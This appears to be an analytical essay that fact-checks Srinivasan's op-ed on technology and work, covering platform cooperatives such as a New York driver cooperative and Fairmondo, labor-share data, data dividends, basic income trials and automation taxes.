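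By 2022 the cooperative had signed up more than 9,000 drivers, and that year they completed 165,000 trips and brought in $6.1 million. That was only enough work to keep about 40 people busy full time at 80 rides a week, or somewhat more if the rides were long, so the cooperative could seldom offer work to most of the drivers who owned it.

The app was the cooperative's biggest problem. The cooperative spent $600,000 on it in 2022, and drivers still lost rides because of bugs. One driver wrote in an internal chat that by late 2023 engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month. That was about all the money left after paying drivers, so there was no surplus to share. Engineers in New York charged $150 to $200 an hour while drivers earned $20 to $40, so each group had reason to resent the other's demands.

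When Tortorici arrived in April 2024, he could not book a ride from the airport because the cooperative had stopped paying for the Google services its app needed. That summer, fewer than 50 drivers worked full time and about as many worked occasionally. They mostly drove disabled passengers under a city transit program, as subcontractors using someone else's software. One of the founders and some of the engineers had kept developing the cooperative's app through a separate company and offered it to drivers in other cities.

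This is an awkward case for Srinivasan, who argues that whoever controls the technology gets the benefit. The drivers owned the cooperative and had votes, but the people who could write and run the code ended up with the app. Legal ownership did not give the drivers control because they could not maintain the software themselves or afford to pay others to do it.

The cooperative survived. Members elected a new board in September 2024, and a year later the cooperative was using its app again. A sister cooperative helped persuade Colorado to cut its registration fee for ride-hailing companies from $115,000 to $16,000, then opened there with the same software.

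### Fairmondo and the $2.36 trillion

Srinivasan's example of a working platform cooperative is Fairmondo, a German online marketplace that he compares to eBay, except that its sellers own it. Its founder, Felix Weth, told Rustrum in *Q&A with Felix Weth of Fairmondo* that it raised its first money by selling cooperative shares through a crowdfunding site. Supporters could therefore become owners without selling anything. At one point, more than 18,700 people and dealers used it to trade around three million products, according to Land der Ideen's *Cooperative online marketplace Fairmondo*. But Tortorici (2025), in *Mapping Platform Cooperatives*, lists Fairmondo among 64 platform cooperatives that have failed or gone inactive.

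Srinivasan also writes that the platform cooperative "already generates more than $2.36 trillion in revenue across the globe", which is the largest factual error in the op-ed. The figure matches one in the World Co-operative Monitor (2015), which put the combined turnover of the world's 300 largest cooperatives and mutuals at $2,360.05 billion in 2013. Few of them have anything to do with platforms. Insurers made up 40% of the 300, and another 32% were in farming and food, according to the International Cooperative Alliance's *6.9% Growth confirms 4 year upward trend in global co-operative business* (2015). The top 300's combined turnover was $2.79 trillion for 2023, according to Co-op News' *World’s top 300 co-ops and mutuals have combined turnover of US$2.79tn*.

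Nobody knows the total revenue of platform cooperatives, but it is tiny by comparison. Tortorici surveyed cooperatives on six continents and identified 27 active ones that were actually platforms. Fourteen had revenue of $50,000 or less in 2023, and only six had more than $1 million. Even if all 27 had taken in $100 million each, far more than they did, the sum would be about a thousandth of Srinivasan's number. The survey missed cooperatives that did not reply, but too few to close that gap.

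The large cooperatives show that democratic ownership can work at scale, and Srinivasan could have cited the figure as evidence of that. But they grew over decades in trades such as farm supply and insurance, where members had a steady need and a business didn't have to beat a heavily funded rival to millions of users.

### The Oaxaca phone network

Much of Srinivasan's optimism about ownership comes from Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, whose community cell phone networks are a major case in *Beyond the Valley*. The big phone companies had not thought it worthwhile to serve many of the region's mountain villages. Starting in 2013, villages bought and ran their own small base stations with help from a nonprofit. Subscribers paid about 40 pesos (a few dollars) a month, most of which stayed in the village.

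The networks show that people without engineering degrees can govern a fairly complicated technology and keep its price low. They are weaker evidence about workplaces, because the owners in Oaxaca are customers, who all want cheap and reliable calls. In a company that its workers own, the members also have to decide who gets the good shifts, how hard people should work and whether to buy a machine that would replace some of them. The villages already had assemblies that were used to running things together, and they had almost no competition. New York's drivers came from all over the world, mostly worked alone and had to compete with Uber.

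### How to get past Uber

Nathan Schneider, who teaches media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, identified the general weakness when he reviewed *Beyond the Valley* in October 2019. He thought Srinivasan had left to others the "sophisticated proposals" needed to loosen the technology giants' hold. Schneider is sympathetic to cooperatives, which he writes about himself, and Srinivasan interviewed him for the book. Schneider welcomed its global range but noted that 16 of its 25 chapters criticize Silicon Valley, mostly in the United States, while fewer than 100 pages deal with examples abroad.

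The most obvious gap is funding. Investors put billions into Uber during its years of losses because they expected to own a valuable company later. A cooperative can't offer investors that ownership without ceasing to be a cooperative. In Tortorici's survey, 15 of the 27 platforms ranked limited access to finance as their main problem, and almost none had received money from banks or venture capitalists. Most of their funding came from members, grants, donations and crowdfunding.

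Cooperatives that lack capital find it hard to grow, and a ride-hailing app needs to be big. Passengers want a car within minutes, which takes many drivers, and drivers won't wait for an app with few passengers. OnLabor's *Paving the Way for Rideshare Cooperatives* suggests that these cooperatives may need public support, since even Uber and Lyft struggled for years to make a profit. Srinivasan doesn't say in the op-ed who should provide that support.

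Internal democracy can also be difficult. Cooperatives told Tortorici that decisions took a long time and that few members took part, especially in the larger ones. Being called a cooperative also doesn't guarantee that workers are in charge. Only 56% of the platforms said that worker-owners were their largest group of workers. But 81% said that workers set the terms of their contracts, either alone or together with the company, which is far more say than an Uber driver has.

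The most practical answer cooperative advocates offer to these problems is to share the software. CoopCycle, for example, is a federation of around 40 bicycle-courier cooperatives that jointly own one platform. The New York drivers have similar plans for other cities. If ten local cooperatives had split the $50,000 monthly bill for the app, each would have paid $5,000, and the New York one might have avoided its crisis. But federation does little to reduce the cost of attracting passengers, which the cooperative in each city has to pay itself.

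Trebor Scholz, who coined the term "platform cooperativism", rejects the comparison with Uber. He told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that cooperatives have historically not replaced large corporations. He pointed instead to Smart, a cooperative that gives freelancers the status of employees. Jacobin's *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires* (2026) defends technology cooperatives as part of a wider effort to rebuild working-class organization. Tortorici describes drivers using the New York cooperative's chat groups to spread word of union rallies.

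These defenses of cooperatives are reasonable, but accepting them means giving up much of what Srinivasan promised. If cooperatives won't replace Uber, most drivers will keep working for Uber, and their pay will depend more on bargaining rights and city rules than on ownership. Automation makes the capital problem worse. Drivers can start a cooperative today because they bring their own cars and labor. A cooperative of driverless taxis would have to buy the vehicles and license the software, and its members would have no driving to contribute.

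## How would he share the gains from automation?

Bargaining rights and cooperatives help people who still have work. Srinivasan proposes paying those whom machines replace, as well as users whose data make technology companies rich. He argues in the op-ed that investors and executives now take the "vast majority" of what automation brings in.

### Who gets the gains now

The usual test of such a claim is the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the United States, it stayed within a fairly narrow band for half a century after the Second World War, so total pay grew about as fast as output. It then fell from 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported in Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. That is the lowest figure since the series began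 in 1947.

In the United States, an hour of work that produced $100 of output in 2000 would produce about $160 now, after inflation. Workers' part of that output rose from about $64 to about $84, so they got roughly $20 of the extra $60. The other two thirds went to profits, interest, rent and replacing worn-out equipment. Two thirds is less than a "vast majority", but Srinivasan is right about the direction. The official figure slightly understates the shift away from workers, because it counts executives' salaries and bonuses as workers' pay. But 2000 came at the end of a boom, and a comparison with a more ordinary year would show a smaller fall in workers' share.

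Workers' share is even lower by a broader measure. Employee pay and benefits make up about half of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from the country's production. This measure covers the whole economy, while the bureau's covers business outside farming and counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay.

ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* disputes that capitalists took what workers lost. ITIF, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund, points out that national income includes the rent homeowners would earn if they let their houses. Wages and salaries rose by 68% between early 2015 and early 2026, but rental income rose by 92%, which ITIF blames on a shortage of housing. This is a fair objection to the broader measure, but it does not explain the fall in the bureau's series, which leaves out owner-occupied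 homes. Fortune (2026) reported that corporate profit margins have also been setting records.

The cause of the fall is harder to settle. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains mostly predate AI, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026). He traces them to a decade of automation, capital spending and companies hiring less after they overstaffed in the pandemic.

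The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attribute to automation 50% to 70% of the growth in inequality between education groups over four decades, a finding that MIT's *LA Times Opinion* (2024) repeats. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that technology had little to do with slow wage growth, and that policy decisions gave employers too much power. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Acemoglu and Restrepo explain which workers fell behind others, while the institute explains why employers could hold down most people's pay. Srinivasan's argument depends partly on both explanations, since he thinks powerful owners choose machines that weaken workers further.

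### Earning and owning

Srinivasan's best-known inequality figure is wrong as he states it. He writes that the top 0.1% of Americans "earns nearly as much as the bottom 90%" combined, but the claim matches an estimate of wealth, not income. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman found that each group held about 22% of the country's household wealth in 2012. Sanders often quoted that estimate, using the verb "owns". For income, Saez, Zucman and Thomas Piketty estimated that the top 0.1% received about 9% of the total before tax and the bottom 90% a little over half. Even the wealth estimate was on the high side. In the Federal Reserve's figures for 2019, the top 0.1% owned less than half as much as the bottom 90%.

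This is the same mistake as in the op-ed's figure for Jeff Bezos's hourly "pay". It matters for policy because an income tax would miss most of a fortune that grows through the rising value of unsold stock.

Srinivasan is more careful in *The digital economy benefits the 1%. Here's how to change that*, a Big Think video in which he speaks of wealth throughout and says that the internet amplified these gaps but did not create them. His numbers are still inconsistent. In the video he says three people own as much as 195 million Americans, while in the op-ed he says they own more than the bottom half of the country, which would be about 165 million.

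### Why companies would owe anything

The op-ed argues that companies must honor a "social contract". Philosophers such as Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau used this idea to explain that people should accept a government's authority because they get something in return, such as safety or the protection of their rights. *A new social contract for technology* (Srinivasan and Ghosh, 2022) extends the idea to technology companies. Dipayan Ghosh worked on technology policy in the Obama White House and on privacy at Facebook.

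Srinivasan and Ghosh reason that a few companies now govern much of public life. In their view, the commercial internet has become a privately controlled public sphere, and its owners have invaded people's privacy, weakened the press and threatened traditional jobs and the economic security they provide. They argue that companies with that much power should accept obligations, as governments do, and they want both corporations and states to follow a set of principles. They favor policies such as privacy by default, open algorithms, antitrust enforcement, payment for data, basic income and support for cooperatives.

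The argument began as a proposed cure for political disinformation in New America's *Digital Deceit 2* (2018), an earlier report of Ghosh's that called for a new social contract based on transparency, privacy and competition. Ghosh and Srinivasan (2021) kept almost the same three headings in *The Future of Platform Power*. Work and income were added later, and they fit less well. Facebook has unusual power over what its users see, which is a reason to give it unusual duties toward them. But a company that buys warehouse robots has no more power over the people it lays off than a company that closes a warehouse because sales are down, so it is not obvious why the first company should owe them more.

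Srinivasan has a better argument in *Beyond the Valley*, where he notes that taxpayers funded much of the research behind the internet. That would justify a public claim on technology companies' profits, whether or not those companies had cut jobs.

### A digital bill of rights

The op-ed says the country should "start with" a digital bill of rights, which would commit the country to technology for the greater good and rethink citizens' roles in technology and work. Srinivasan was joining an existing campaign. Khanna (2018) had argued in *Facebook's and Google's Breaches Show It's Time* that Americans needed new rights online and that Congress had done nothing after large leaks of personal data.

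Srinivasan's later proposals were more specific. PBS SoCal's *Beyond Silicon Valley*, which covers a fall 2020 interview, reports that he wanted privacy and anti-surveillance measures, limits on AI and facial recognition, a crackdown on data brokers, antitrust action against the largest companies, and reform of Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. According to UCLA, he and Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of basic income, discussed regulating technology companies as public utilities.

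These rights would protect people mainly as users and citizens. An Amazon worker whose scanner counts boxes could benefit from the limits on surveillance, depending on how Congress wrote them, but none of the rights covers pay or dismissal by software. The rights also wouldn't redistribute money by themselves. They could matter to Srinivasan's next proposal, though, because people can't charge a company for data it may take without asking.

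### What Facebook could pay

Srinivasan asks readers to imagine that Facebook paid its users for their data, and he mentions its 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. Facebook had about 2.3 billion monthly users at the end of that year, so sharing all of its revenue would have given each user about $24 for the year. Sharing all of its $22.1 billion profit would have given each user less than $10.

Facebook took in more per American user because advertisers pay more to reach Americans. Its revenue per user in the United States and Canada was about $112. Even if it had divided its entire worldwide revenue only among American adults, each would have received about $18 a month.

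| Annual payment | Per person | Cost for all 255 million US adults in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's revenue per user worldwide, 2018 | $24 | $6 billion |
| Facebook's revenue per user in the US and Canada, 2018 | $112 | $29 billion |
| $500 a month, as in Stockton | $6,000 | $1.5 trillion |
| $1,000 a month, as Yang proposed | $12,000 | $3.1 trillion |

Users also already get something for their data, so "for free" is a poor description. In 2019 Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published experiments in which they offered people money to give up Facebook for a month. The median user wanted about $48, twice what Facebook earned from an average user in a year. Some of that value exists only because everyone's friends are there, so the result doesn't prove that people are happy with the bargain.

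Srinivasan seems uneasy about treating data as goods for sale. In *Beyond Silicon Valley*, from Forward with Andrew Yang, he discussed data as "an expression of life force". If data are part of a person, paying for them may do harm by making surveillance look like a fair trade, and the poorest users would have the most reason to accept. The money would also be poorly targeted for his purpose, because a laid-off warehouse worker would get no more than the executive who laid her off.

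### Basic income and its trials

A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work, so it would at least reach people who lose their jobs. Srinivasan mentions trials in Stockton, California, and in Sweden, Finland and Spain, but he proposes no amount. Giving every American adult Stockton's $500 a month in 2019 would have cost about $1.5 trillion, roughly a third of all federal spending and more than six times federal corporate income tax revenue. The net cost would be lower, since better-off people would pay much of their $6,000 back in taxes. But $6,000 is only about a fifth of the annual Amazon warehouse wage Srinivasan cites, so it would be a poor replacement for even a badly paid job.

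Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes Yang's plan for twice that sum, which he defended by forecasting that technology would take the jobs of one in three American workers within 12 years.

None of the trials paid everybody. Finland's gave 560 euros a month to 2,000 unemployed people and had already ended when the op-ed came out. Stockton's began in February 2019, funded by private donations, and paid 125 people $500 a month for two years. The organizers chose them at random from neighborhoods with incomes at or below the city's median. The researchers Stacia West and Amy Castro Baker compared them with about 200 people who got nothing. After a year, the share with full-time jobs had risen from 28% to 40% among those paid and from 32% to 37% in the comparison group. Recipients were also less anxious and depressed.

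That result contradicted predictions of idleness, but the difference between the two increases was small, at seven percentage points, or about nine people. The gains in mental health did not last through the second year, when the pandemic disrupted people's lives.

A larger trial had less encouraging results for work. White (2025) notes in *From innovation to inequality* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was involved with OpenResearch, the organization behind the trial. For three years from late 2020, 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. White incorrectly writes that all 3,000 received $1,000. Participants were between 21 and 40 and had low or moderate incomes.

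Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues published the employment results in 2024. People who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. They earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. Most cut back slightly, if at all, and nearly everyone ended up with more money. They used much of the extra time for leisure and did not find noticeably better jobs. They spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more help to other people.

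Both trials tested basic income under easier conditions than Srinivasan has in mind. Jobs were still available, and local taxpayers did not pay for the scheme. Alaska comes closer to a permanent, universal scheme because it has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part time. The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, which is too little to live on.

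### Charging the companies that cut jobs

Srinivasan would have "the companies responsible for eliminating jobs" pay at least part of the cost. He doesn't explain how to identify them, and this is the weakest part of his plan.

An insurer might buy claims software and dismiss 100 clerks. A new competitor could then open with the same software and only 20 clerks. The competitor would pay nothing because it had eliminated no jobs, and it could use that advantage to take the insurer's customers. If the insurer then laid off more people, it may be unclear whether the cause was automation or lost sales. A company can also shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone, by leaving posts empty, and AI seems to have affected young office workers so far through reduced hiring.

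Companies would have good reason to blame layoffs on something other than automation. In March 2025, New York State added a box to its mass-layoff form for employers to report automation as a cause. Hundreds of companies filed the form over the next few months, and none ticked the box, even though they would not have been charged for doing so. A tax would make companies even more reluctant to report automation.

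A government can tax companies without determining why workers lost their jobs. American employers already pay higher unemployment insurance taxes after they lay people off, whatever the reason. Congress could raise those rates, though that might discourage hiring. Or it could stop taxing workers more heavily than machines. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%, which makes it profitable to replace a worker with a machine that is no more productive. The simplest choice is a higher tax on profits, which would apply to the gains from automation, outsourcing and weak unions. It fits Srinivasan's argument better than his own levy does, because he objects to how companies divide the gains and praises machines that made Swedish miners safer.

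### Cheaper goods, and jobs instead of checks

Workers can also share in the gains from automation as customers. When machines make something cheaper to produce and companies compete for buyers, the price falls, and everyone's pay buys more. Machines replaced most farm workers, for example, and Americans went from spending 17% of their disposable income on food in 1960 to less than 10% in 2019.

Srinivasan leaves lower prices out of his account of who gains from automation, and he should include them. But lower prices give everyone a small gain, while the loss falls on particular people. Cheaper parcels don't make up for the wages of a packer who loses their job. Competition also has to be strong enough to push prices down, and record profit margins suggest that companies have kept a good part of their savings.

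A second objection is that people want work as well as money. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested this among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They gave some people paid work and others about the same money without work, and those with work had clearly better mental health. Two thirds of the workers said they would rather keep working without pay than take cash and stop. People in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill their days, so Americans might answer differently.

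Srinivasan largely agrees with this objection. In the Big Think video, he says that workers who lose out should get new jobs that are "dignified" and secure, and only then mentions "other outcomes". But he is skeptical of the jobs on offer. In a 2026 conversation at Web Summit Qatar, reported by UCLA, he recalled Altman and Oracle's Larry Ellison promising tens of thousands of jobs and asked, "What jobs? Where?"

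### What AI company leaders offer

The heads of AI companies now make some of the same proposals. Balcazar writes in *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too* that Altman and others have said AI will benefit everyone through lower prices and a universal income. He argues that companies have to raise profits and keep up with competitors, so they won't redistribute the gains unless someone makes them. He also doubts that workers will unite to demand redistribution, since AI helps some of them and hurts others.

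Altman's most detailed plan does involve compulsion. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed that large companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their value every year. A similar tax on private land would add to the fund. Every adult would receive an annual payment in money and shares, which he guessed could reach $13,500 within a decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, suggested in 2025 that AI companies might give the government about 3% of the revenue from their models. On revenue of $100 billion, that would come to about $11 a year for each American adult.

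Altman's plan is more generous than anything in the op-ed, and in one way more radical, because it would transfer ownership. After ten years the public would hold about 22% of each company if nobody sold. But the shares would be spread among some 250 million people, most of whom would never vote, and the other owners could outvote them even if they all did. The companies would still decide which jobs to automate and how closely to monitor the remaining workers.

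Srinivasan wants workers to help make those decisions. In the video he says they should have power over the design of the platforms that define future work, and he thinks this can coexist with Silicon Valley and Amazon. The basic income he proposes would not give them that power either. It would give them some leverage in negotiations by making it easier to turn down a bad job, but anyone living on the payment would depend on whoever sets its size. In 2016, for example, Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, facing a budget shortfall, cut the state's oil dividend roughly in half.
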